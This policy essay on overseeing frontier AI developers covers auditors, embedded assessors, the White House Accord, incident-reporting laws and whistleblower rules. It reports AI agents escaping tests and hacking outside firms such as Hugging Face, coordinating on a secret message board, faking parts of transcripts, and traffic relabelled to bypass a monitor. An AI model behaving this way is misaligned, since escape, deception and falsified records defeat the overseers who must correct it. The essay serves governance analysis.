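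The company also has to choose whether its own employees or an outside firm will do the work. Employees know the systems and can see sensitive material without it leaving the company, but outsiders may doubt their independence. An outside firm looks more independent and can start sooner, but it would need broad access to secrets, may know little about frontier models, and may want to sell the company other services. Gomez and colleagues favour a permanent chief audit executive who brings in outside specialists when needed, although this requires more coordination. Between 2018 and 2024, the British bank Monzo moved from a fully outsourced audit function to a largely internal one.

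Deciding how often to audit is harder. Other industries typically audit high-risk areas once a year, but an AI developer may release several models in that time. Quarterly audits would be more current, but would take safety staff away from their work for interviews and paperwork. Continuous automated checks need a large initial investment and people to supervise them. A company could also order a quick review of an unexpected problem. Gomez and colleagues expect such a review to take six to eight weeks.

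An internal auditor would help the evaluator with the shortened test more than a Compliance review would, because the auditor could ask whether six days of testing were enough and report the answer directly to the board. But unless the board delayed the release, even a quick review would probably finish after it. The proposal is based on experience in other industries, not on a trial at an AI developer. As Schuett recognised, the auditor's independence may also be hard to maintain in a fast-moving company still led by its founders.

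### Outside assessors with a desk in the building

A more demanding proposal is to place people from other organisations inside the company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, September 2026) recommends giving independent assessors the same access as employees who do similar work, including to systems, staff and documents. The assessors would stay permanently, much as US regulators keep at least two resident inspectors at every nuclear plant. They would examine how the company monitors its own agents, what it lets those agents do, and whether its models are aligned.

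The proposal builds on a small trial. In March 2026, one employee of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat part of its system for monitoring internal agents. The evaluator found that changing a single setting relabelled an agent's traffic so that it bypassed the monitor. Another flaw left some agents' calls unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it within a day of hearing about it. METR judged that some of the weaknesses would have been very hard to spot without knowing Anthropic's infrastructure, which is good evidence for having an evaluator on site. But METR's report described no formal procedure for what would happen if Anthropic declined to fix a weakness.

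Charnock and colleagues would fill that gap with an escalation procedure:

1. Assessors give their findings to a named senior employee responsible for safety, who must review them and oversee the company's response.
2. If a concern is serious or remains unresolved, it goes to the board or another oversight body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Trust.
3. If that also fails, an especially serious concern goes to a government body, in a largely unredacted report.

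They leave the third step out of the package they want companies to adopt immediately. They call it a priority for later because companies may refuse to host assessors who can report them to the government, and nobody can currently force them to. The first step also has a weakness. Their example of a suitable employee is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who also approves releases, and they acknowledge that such a person may want to play down a difficult finding. They include the second step for this reason.

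Assessors would also publish detailed reports at least every quarter. The company could remove sensitive information but not findings that merely make it look bad, and the assessors would say whether the cuts affected their conclusions. Individual assessors would keep any legal right to blow the whistle.

Giving outside assessors this access would create several problems for companies. Engineers would have to set it up and supervise it, and the assessors would inevitably see some trade secrets. Courts might order the release of board minutes and incident reports that the company had shared. Staff might censor themselves or move sensitive conversations elsewhere. Over the years, assessors might grow too friendly with the people they assess or start hoping for a job at the company. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating assessors and imposing a waiting period before they can join a developer,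 but they admit that few people have the necessary skills.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has committed the company to hosting assessors with ongoing access, and Sam Altman has promised to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's at OpenAI. Mowshowitz noted in late October that Anthropic's filing still included the plan.

### The White House Accord

The US government has asked for a similar structure without making it law. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them on that occasion.

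*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers in the accord's two-page text. Companies should have controls that monitor their models' capabilities and alignment and stop the models from getting into other people's systems. An internal team should check that the controls work and that somebody fixes the problems it finds. An independent outside auditor or evaluator should also assess the controls. An independent committee of the board should receive reports from all of these people and make sure that the company acts on them.

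In early December the signatories, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, met the administration's AI task force and agreed dates (also covered in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies also "aim" for an independent board committee to have met by then to review compliance.

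The accord would give directors at all six companies much of what Blue Bell's and Boeing's boards lacked. Its obvious weakness is that the pledges are voluntary. Trump called them morally binding, but they create no new regulatory requirements. Stan points out that the accord sets no date for auditors to finish their work, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract. The reports also go only to the board. If a committee reads an alarming audit and does nothing, the accord provides no further step of the kind Charnock and colleagues want.

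A company's public promise to have a safety committee may have some legal effect through directors' duty of oversight. If a director of a Delaware company that made this promise never asks for the committee's reports, a shareholder suing that director would have a stronger case than if the company had promised nothing.

### What METR and Redwood could see at OpenAI

How much an outside auditor learns depends on the terms of the visit, as an inquiry at OpenAI in summer 2026 showed. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, OpenAI let two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in to investigate. They published their results in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

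OpenAI gave them extensive access. It had planned a two-day visit but invited them back twice, for six days in all. It gave them about 1.2 million entries from a message board that the agents had secretly used, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They took no payment, though OpenAI covered the cost of using its models to analyse the data, which they estimated at roughly $400,000.

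The return visits let the investigators estimate how much of the relevant activity they had seen, which an auditor limited to two days could not have done. At first they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third visit, OpenAI ran a simple search for every agent that had touched the message board, which produced 1,196. The investigators then drew 100 messages at random and tried to find the agent that had written each one. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

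They also reported that they could not question the main model involved, which OpenAI said was unavailable to its own researchers too. They could request data from OpenAI's infrastructure but not search for it themselves. There was so much material that they had to delegate much of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

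OpenAI set the dates for the assignment, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data came from the last week. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes the assignment as covering only 7 to 13 July. Yet by OpenAI's own account, agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, and the compromise of OpenAI's systems continued after 13 July.

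The two sides agreed on seven questions, all about the models, their instructions, their behaviour and the test they were taking. They excluded the questions of whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach went, and whether OpenAI was investigating and fixing the problem properly. The inquiry therefore could not establish who at OpenAI had known what, or when its directors heard. An auditor working for a board would probably start with those two questions.

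OpenAI could also redact any non-public information except the broad scope and terms of the inquiry. The investigators said OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* wrote that it "cannot be called an independent report in any sense" and argued that OpenAI could punish unwelcome conclusions by refusing access next time.

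OpenAI probably didn't have full control of the report's text, because it would likely have cut some of the unflattering detail, such as the finding that agents had faked parts of about 7% of the transcripts. The concern about future access is still valid, because METR and Redwood were there by invitation. OpenAI's dismissal of staff who had dealt with outside evaluators may also make it harder for the next investigators to find nine researchers willing to talk.

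OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the security firm CrowdStrike helped validate key findings and that METR and Redwood's work informed its analysis. This does not mean they endorsed the report. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before it was published, and checking its claims was outside the scope of their work.

### OpenAI's board in 2023

The best-known attempt by an AI company's board to act against its management failed. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Four days later, after a revolt by employees and heavy pressure from investors, he was set to return and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving, as Stokel-Walker recounts.

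Helen Toner, one of those directors, said in a May 2024 podcast interview that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter and that Altman had not told it he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. She also said he had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so directors could not tell how well those processes were working. In October 2023, two executives had come to the board with complaints about Altman and screenshots to support them.

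The Optimist (2025), by the journalist Keach Hagey, reports that Microsoft tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in India without the approval of a safety board it ran jointly with OpenAI. OpenAI's independent directors learned of this only when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a long board meeting. If this is right, the board had a safety process to rely on, but management had not told it that Microsoft had skipped the process.

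In October 2025, Ilya Sutskever gave a deposition in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He testified that, while he was the company's chief scientist and a director, he had written a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another, and had sent it to the independent directors as a disappearing email. He had not shown it to Altman because he feared Altman would find a way to make the problem go away. Most of the screenshots in the memo came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. Sutskever admitted that he had not checked some of the claims with the people they concerned, and said he had since learned how much first-hand knowledge matters.

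Altman said he disagreed significantly with Toner's recollection. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after the crisis, replied in The Economist that ChatGPT had been a research project built on a model that was already available, and that they had found Altman forthcoming. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed more than 30,000 documents for a committee of the new board. It found a breakdown of trust, and concluded that the old board had acted within its powers but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It also found that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not driven the decision to remove him, and criticised the directors for acting without a full inquiry and without giving him a chance to respond.

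These accounts conflict less than they seem to. The old board could have dismissed Altman over his honesty rather than any particular product, and still believed that it needed honest information to oversee safety. WilmerHale worked for a board that had a stake in its findings, and OpenAI published only a summary of them. But Sutskever's testimony supports the criticism of the process, because it shows that directors relied on a secret file whose claims nobody had fully checked.

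An internal auditor with a right to see the safety records could have established what Altman had told the directors and whether it was accurate, without an executive having to collect screenshots. But better evidence might not have saved the decision to remove him, since more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and many of them stood to gain from a planned share sale. A safety committee that used its power to delay a release for a few weeks might well meet less resistance, because a delay would affect staff and investors much less than the removal of a popular chief executive.

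## The case for mandatory reports to government

A board can make a reluctant chief executive deal with a finding, but directors owe their duties to one company, which may lose money if outsiders learn of it. Supporters of mandatory reporting want a government body to learn of serious incidents whether or not the company would choose to disclose them. California and the European Union already have mandatory reporting laws for frontier developers, and New York and Illinois will follow in January 2027. The argument for these laws is strong, but they cover much less than their names suggest.

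### Why companies disclose too little

The argument for mandatory reports holds even if companies are honest. A developer that discloses an incident suffers most of the harm, through bad press, nervous customers and questions from investors. Most of the benefit goes to others, such as firms that can now check their servers and rivals whose agents may have the same fault. Suppose disclosure would cost the developer $10 million in lost business and save five other firms $4 million each. The six firms together would be $10 million better off, but a manager who looks only at the developer's accounts would still keep quiet.

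Companies have a good reason to volunteer incidents that outsiders would probably discover, because hiding an incident and then having to admit it looks worse than disclosing it at the start. They have much less reason to volunteer other incidents, which a regulator can learn about only if the company reports them.

Competition also discourages disclosure, because a developer that publishes its failures when others don't looks like the most dangerous one. A reporting rule that binds every developer removes that disadvantage. Criminal investigations are unlikely to bring the incidents to light. Fischer and Presta (2026) point out in *AI Goes Off Script* that the main US anti-hacking law requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, which is hard to show when an AI agent acted on its own.

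Mandatory reports could also reveal patterns across developers. Suppose three developers rent test environments from the same contractor, and each has one agent escape through the same badly chosen setting. Each developer will probably treat its escape as a one-off and fix only its own copy. An agency that received all three reports could warn the contractor's other customers.

Nobody currently knows how many times AI models have escaped from tests. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all said their models had broken out of tests and hacked real organisations in the summer of 2026. Many of the companies' researchers thought that hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes might have happened. Voluntary reports can't establish the number. A company that publishes twenty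 incidents may have worse agents than one that publishes two, but it may also have better monitors or more candid managers. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists evaluating safeguards and estimating risks for insurance among the uses of incident reports. Both uses require something close to an incident rate, which can't be calculated unless every company reports.

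California's legislators made a similar argument when they passed *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). In its opening findings, they acknowledged that the major developers had already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but wrote that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient".

A reporting law does much less to shorten the time a company takes to discover an incident, because the law's deadlines start only at discovery. Anthropic, for example, took 72 days to find its model's false homicide tip.

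### What the laws require

As of December 2026, three reporting regimes that matter to frontier developers are in force. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The EU AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The US securities rule on cybersecurity incidents dates from 2023 and was not written with AI in mind.

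New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, legislators then amended it, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for staff at AI companies (Kodama and Chen, 2026). Fischer and Presta note that Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time, with the same 72-hour reporting deadline and essentially the same definition of an incident.

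| Regime | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Confidentiality | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force) | Any of four kinds of "critical safety incident" | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for 24-hour reports, a suitable authority such as the police | Exempt from public-records law; the state publishes anonymised annual information | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers |
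| New York RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Essentially California's definition | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Law largely follows California's | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice (in force) | "Serious incident" | "Without undue delay" in the Act; 2, 5, 10 or 15 days in the Code | European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
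| US securities rule (in force) | Cybersecurity incident that is material to investors | Four business days after the company decides it is material | Securities and Exchange Commission, in a public filing | None, though the US attorney general can allow a delay for national security or public safety | SEC enforcement; investors may also sue |
| US federal guide and task force (no legal force) | Control incidents; breaches, hacks and jailbreaks | "Immediately", according to the task force | Federal officials, through a process still under construction | Not settled | None |

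In California, the duty to report falls on any company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, or has begun to. A "large" frontier developer is one that, with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Only large developers face the civil penalty, so a smaller company that trained a frontier model would have the duty but not the fine. The four kinds of critical safety incident are:

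1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
4. A model uses deception against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". Behaviour in a test designed to elicit such deception does not count.

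"Catastrophic risk" has a high threshold. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade its developer's or user's control.

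The report can be short. It must give the date, describe the event plainly, explain why it qualifies and state whether it was associated with internal use of a model. The company can amend the report later. Members of the public can also file reports through the same portal, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*. The office may pass companies' reports to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies or the federal government, but the public can't obtain them through a records request. That restriction addresses much of the companies' concern about publicising how a safeguard failed.

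Large developers must also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they communicate to the office. These summaries are also confidential. Companies often use their best models internally for weeks or months before release, so the summaries may give the state its earliest warning of a new danger.

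The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* gives 1 January 2027 as the due date for the first annual report on critical safety incidents, which may provide the first public count of them. The report will contain only anonymised, aggregated information, but even the total would be useful. If the total is zero after the summer of 2026, legislators will have a good reason to review the definition of a critical safety incident.

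Kodama and Chen explain that the EU AI Act's safety duties apply to companies that have used at least 10^25 operations to train a model deployed in the EU, unless the AI Office gives them a waiver. That threshold is a tenth of California's. A "serious incident" is one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

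The Code of Practice sets specific deadlines for reporting "without undue delay". Its signatories, who include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. They must send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The reports must cover the root cause, the chain of events and any action the company has taken or recommends. Meta did not sign the Code and must show by other means that it complies with the Act.

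The EU's penalties are also far larger. For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, a fine of 3% of revenue is $1.5 billion, while California's maximum for failing to report an incident is $1 million. A fine that small won't persuade a company to disclose an embarrassing incident, so California is relying more on companies' wish to obey the law and their fear of a public lawsuit by the state attorney general.

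The securities rule, by contrast, is meant to keep investors informed. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, explain that a listed company must describe a material incident's nature, scope, timing and likely effect on the business. The rule doesn't apply to privately held developers. The larger a listed company is, the worse an incident has to be to affect its share price, and a frightening event in a test may cost the company almost nothing.

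Most other countries have gone less far. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements in several areas, including reporting incidents and sharing near misses. China has a general four-phase framework for emergencies, and *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Zhang and Kodama, 2025) recommended that Chinese regulators fit duties for frontier developers into it.

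### What Washington asks for

No US federal law specifically addresses incidents like those of 2026. The federal guide on control incidents ends with a stage called "Report", which has three practices: coordinating with affected parties, notifying government and sharing information publicly. Companies are not legally required to follow the guide.

In October, Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form on the department's website. The president's AI task force, called the Super Intelligence Force, responded that disclosing and remedying such incidents was a national security obligation, not a voluntary step. Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, notes that the statement specified no enforcement mechanism or penalty. Without a statute, the obligation is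 closer to a forceful request, although a company that wants federal contracts may well treat it as binding.

The White House's AI task force adopted its charter on 15 October, Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. This started a 120-day period for working out how the government should handle AI, which ends in mid-February 2027. According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, will build a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. The task force discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting.

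In November the task force discussed how to get critical sectors to report AI-powered cyberattacks against them. Constantin (2026), in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*, adds that the law behind much of the current cyber information sharing between companies and government was due to expire the following month.

Congress has considered going further. One bill would require companies to report dangerous behaviour, such as a model's attempts to evade human oversight. Its sponsor called it a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill". A Senate proposal would let the commerce secretary seek evidence that developers are taking precautions under a "duty of care". Neither had become law by the end of November 2026, and any bill not passed before the current Congress ends in early January will lapse.

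Even when Congress requires reports, they can take years to arrive. In 2022 it passed a law to make operators of critical infrastructure report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. It did so partly because attacks such as those on SolarWinds and Colonial Pipeline had shown the limits of voluntary cooperation. The detailed rule missed its statutory deadline. In July 2026 officials expected to finish it by September (SC Media, *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September*, 2026), but on 10 November it was still awaiting White House review (Mascellino, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, 2026).

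### Copied files at an engineering firm

A hypothetical case shows how these regimes would work. Suppose a large US developer is testing an unreleased model. The developer's shares trade in New York, it sells other models in Europe, and it has signed the Code of Practice. It asks an agent to find weaknesses in a practice network. On Tuesday 1 December 2026, the agent finds a way onto the internet, guesses a password at an engineering firm unconnected to the test, and copies 400 design files. An employee of the developer notices on Thursday 3 December. Nobody is injured, the firm's server keeps running, and the files contain no personal information.

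This is a control incident under the federal guide, because nobody told the agent to leave the practice network. NSA (2026) lists "system compromise" and "data exfiltration" as examples of what such incidents can involve, and this one involves both. The guide recommends that the developer contact the engineering firm, notify the government and make some public disclosure. The task force would want to be told immediately, but the developer isn't legally required to do any of this.

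**California** probably does not require a report. The agent did not touch the model's weights, and the damage is far below $1 billion. The developer did lose control of the agent, but the law covers loss of control only when it causes "death or bodily injury". The remaining ground for a report is deception. If the agent disguised its traffic so that the monitor would miss it, the developer has to decide whether this demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk". If it did, the developer must report to the Office of Emergency Services by 18 December. The developer makes that judgment first, and its lawyers could reasonably conclude that it did not. State officials judged that OpenAI's much larger Hugging Face incident fell below the threshold.

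In December, no report is due under the New York or Illinois law, because neither is in force. If the same event happened in January, the developer would apply much the same definition and probably reach the same conclusion. The 72-hour deadline would matter only if the event met that definition.

**The European Union.** A report to the AI Office is probably due by 8 December, but the developer could dispute this. The Code gives signatories five days to report a "serious cybersecurity breach", and breaking into a company and taking 400 files sounds like one. However, the Act's definition of a serious incident doesn't mention such breaches, and the developer could argue that copying design files is not "serious harm to property". As Fischer and Presta explain, the Commission has stated that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance isn't binding.

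The developer could also argue that its unreleased model falls outside the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". This argument would fail if the agent had been running on a model already on the market. A cautious signatory would report anyway, and OpenAI did notify the AI Office about Hugging Face.

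Under the securities rule, the developer probably has nothing to file. The rule defines a cybersecurity incident as one that endangers the company's own information systems or the information on them, and this incident endangered someone else's. The event would also have to be material to investors. If the engineering firm is listed and its designs are valuable, it may have to file within four business days of deciding that the theft is material.

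Data-breach laws in all 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain kinds of personal information. These files contained no such information. If they had, the engineering firm would normally have had to notify the people concerned.

The engineering firm can do neither of these things until it knows about the intrusion, and none of the reporting regimes described here clearly requires the developer to tell the firm. The California and EU reports go to government offices, and the guide's advice to contact affected parties is voluntary. This seems to be the worst gap, because the firm could change its passwords within hours of being told.

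Whether a report is required would depend more on small changes to the facts than on the seriousness of what the agent did. If it had disabled a machine on the firm's factory floor and broken a worker's wrist, California would require a report, because loss of control would have caused bodily injury. Yet the agent's behaviour, and what it revealed about the developer's controls, could be the same in both cases.

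### GovAI's seven recommendations

Zaheed Kara's September 2026 paper for GovAI, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, proposes changes to the state and EU rules. According to the paper, although several jurisdictions had reporting laws, the public learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, firms whose systems AI agents had breached and the developers' own announcements. Each recommendation addresses a gap in those laws.

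1. **Include near misses.** Most of the present triggers require harm. If the agent had reached the engineering firm's login page, tried three passwords and given up, the developer would very probably have nothing to report anywhere.
2. **Include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.** Agents often escape during tests, before a model is on sale. California's law covers internal use, but its deception category excludes tests designed to elicit deception, and the EU's exclusion for models in development leaves room for argument.
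3. **Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.** The EU rules don't require an outside investigation. METR and Redwood could examine the Hugging Face incident only because OpenAI invited them.
4. **Require more reliable agent attribution.** Attribution means tracing an action back to the agent, and the company, responsible for it. A firm that finds strange activity in its logs may have no idea whose agent caused it, or that it was an agent at all.
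5. **Specify what data developers must preserve.** An investigator can do little if the company has deleted the agent's transcripts. SB 53 makes companies keep unredacted copies of the documents they publish for five years, but its reporting section says nothing about logs. The Code requires signatories to keep their incident documentation for at least five years, which doesn't help much if the raw data was never part of it.
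6. **Pilot safe harbour arrangements.** A company that reports candidly and early may be handing evidence to people who want to punish it.
7. **Require plans to fix failures, check that companies carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.** California's report needs only four pieces of information, and a remedy isn't one of them. The Code does ask for corrective measures, but the EU rules don't require developers to share what they learn with one another routinely.

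The first two recommendations would extend the law to cover the engineering firm's case, and they need little more than new wording. Attribution could do more in the long run, because it would let victims report incidents the developer hasn't noticed. It is also harder to achieve, because an agent that is already ignoring its instructions might remove its identifying label. The label would have to be somewhere the agent can't reach, such as the network equipment that carries its traffic.

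The third recommendation depends on finding investigators who understand frontier models, have no stake in the developer and are free at short notice. Few people meet all three conditions. A government could start with a small team and reserve it for the worst cases.

### Duplicate duties, busy agencies and vague triggers

From January 2027 a developer could owe reports on the same event to California, New York, Illinois and the EU, with deadlines from 24 hours to 15 days. A publicly listed developer may also have to file with the SEC. Other industries already complain about overlapping requirements. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization*, an article by a consultant to energy and water companies, describes how a single cyber incident at a utility can require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition. Filling in these reports takes engineers away from containing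 the incident.

For AI, the burden looks manageable so far. The three states use nearly the same definition, so a company can write one report and send it to all three. To avoid duplication, California's Office of Emergency Services can also designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document with reporting standards at least roughly as strict as the state's, and a developer can then choose to comply with that instead. A developer that chooses this option and falls short of the federal standard breaks California law, so even voluntary federal guidance could become enforceable against it.

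Governments could reduce duplication further by agreeing on what each report is for. Healey (2026) argues in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?* that policymakers who want to harmonise cyber reporting need to tie it to public policy purposes. A single form with a single deadline would serve some purposes badly. For example, an agency that wants to warn other potential victims needs a few technical facts within hours, whereas one that wants to improve safety standards can wait two months for a root cause.

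The Frontier Model Forum's worry that reports would swamp agencies is harder to dismiss. If there really were thousands of escapes in one summer, a rule that also covered near misses could produce tens of thousands of reports a year. But Fischer and Presta judge that no breakout so far has clearly met the states' definition, so officials may receive very few reports under the present laws.

A regulator could choose a rule between those extremes. It could require a prompt, full report when an agent has entered someone else's system, and a monthly table of near misses with a line for each. Analysts could search the tables for clusters without investigating every entry, but they would still need money and expertise. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* lists government resourcing among the needs of a purpose-built regime. If a legislature requires reports without paying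 for anyone to read them, the reports will have some value after a disaster but won't prevent one.

Vague triggers do more damage than either of the other problems. When an agent copies some files, it isn't obvious whether that meets a trigger such as "materially increased catastrophic risk" or "serious harm to property", and the company that has to decide would usually prefer not to report. Broader wording also causes problems. Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* compares the choice to defining a cyber incident inside a company. If the definition is too narrow, staff miss attacks; if it is too wide, they waste time; and if it is too complicated, the attacker does more harm while they work out whether it applies. Apollo, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, proposes that developers notify the government within 24 hours of discovering an incident that threatens national security.

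One remedy is to base the reporting requirement on what the agent did, which logs can record, rather than on how much danger its actions revealed. A law could require a report whenever an agent gains access to a computer system that its operator neither owns nor has permission to use. An engineer could apply that test in a few minutes. It would catch some trivial events, such as an agent opening a file that a company had left unprotected, and it would miss a model that deceives its developer without entering such a system. The law would still need a broader category for deception, which somebody would have to interpret.

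Quick deadlines are also less of a problem if the first report can be incomplete. California allows amendments, and the Code's sequence of initial, intermediate and final reports gives engineers time to find the root cause. In the engineering firm's case, the developer could report on the first day that an agent had entered an outside server and copied files, say that it did not yet know how, and add the cause later without having to correct the first report.

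## The case for protecting employees who report outside the company

Voluntary disclosure, board oversight and mandatory reporting all depend on someone at the company admitting that a finding exists. Directors can't ask about an escape that a manager has filed as a software bug. An auditor who samples twenty alarms won't see one that somebody deleted, and California's 15-day reporting deadline doesn't help if the company has decided that nothing reportable happened. Only the people who saw a buried finding can reveal it, so supporters of whistleblower protection want the law to make it safe for those people to tell someone with the power to act.

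Protection might also discourage managers from burying findings, because a manager who wants to hide an incident needs everyone who knows about it to keep quiet. Suppose twenty people have seen the log of an escape, and each has a 1% chance of reporting it to an authority. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is about 18%. If legal protection raises each person's chance to 5%, that figure rises to about 64%. The inputs to this example are invented, and in practice colleagues influence one another.

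### How whistleblower law works

In nearly every US state, an employer can dismiss a worker for any reason the law doesn't forbid. Whistleblower laws forbid dismissing a worker for making certain kinds of reports to certain kinds of recipients. If a report falls outside those limits, the employer can dismiss the worker and may also sue for breach of a confidentiality agreement.

Some of these laws protect only employees, while others include contractors and former staff. Most cover reports that the employer has broken a law, and the worker usually needs only a reasonable belief that it did. They usually cover reports to regulators, the police and managers. US laws rarely protect a worker who goes to a journalist.

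Retaliation is hard to prove because employers seldom write down that they are dismissing someone for speaking up. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) gives the example of a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sex discrimination against a male colleague. She denies the accusation, and outsiders can't tell which account is true.

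Many modern whistleblower laws split the burden of proof. The worker must show that the report probably contributed to the dismissal. The employer must then show, by the much higher standard of "clear and convincing" evidence, that it would have dismissed the worker anyway. A worker who wins can typically get the job back, along with lost pay, damages and legal fees.

Congress has mostly written whistleblower protections one industry at a time, often after a disaster. The collapse of the energy company Enron led to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and the 2008 financial crisis led to the Dodd-Frank Act. No single federal law covers every private employer. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but it protects only government employees.

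This leaves a large gap for AI, because a company can do something dangerous without breaking any law. Sayidali and colleagues imagine an employee who warned a government body that an OpenAI model might break out of its test environment, as one later did when it reached Hugging Face's systems. It is unclear whether the law would have protected that employee, since running a poorly isolated test was not obviously illegal.

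### OpenAI's exit agreements

The issue became public in May 2024, when the news site Vox reported that OpenAI was asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. According to the San Francisco Public Press, William Saunders, a safety researcher who had left that February, later told a Senate committee that people who signed the agreement could not tell anyone they had done so.

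Another researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused to sign, risking nearly $2 million in equity. After the Vox report, Sam Altman said he had not known about the clause and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested shares. OpenAI dropped the terms and released former employees from them. Press coverage turned out to be Kokotajlo's best protection, but employees can't count on getting it.

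In June 2024, Kokotajlo, Saunders and eleven other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws were of little use because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked AI companies for four commitments:

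1. Do not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and do not punish such criticism by withholding earned equity.
2. Set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
3. Let current and former staff discuss risks publicly, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. Do not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

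The fourth request goes further than any US law described here, since it would let an employee give company secrets to the public.

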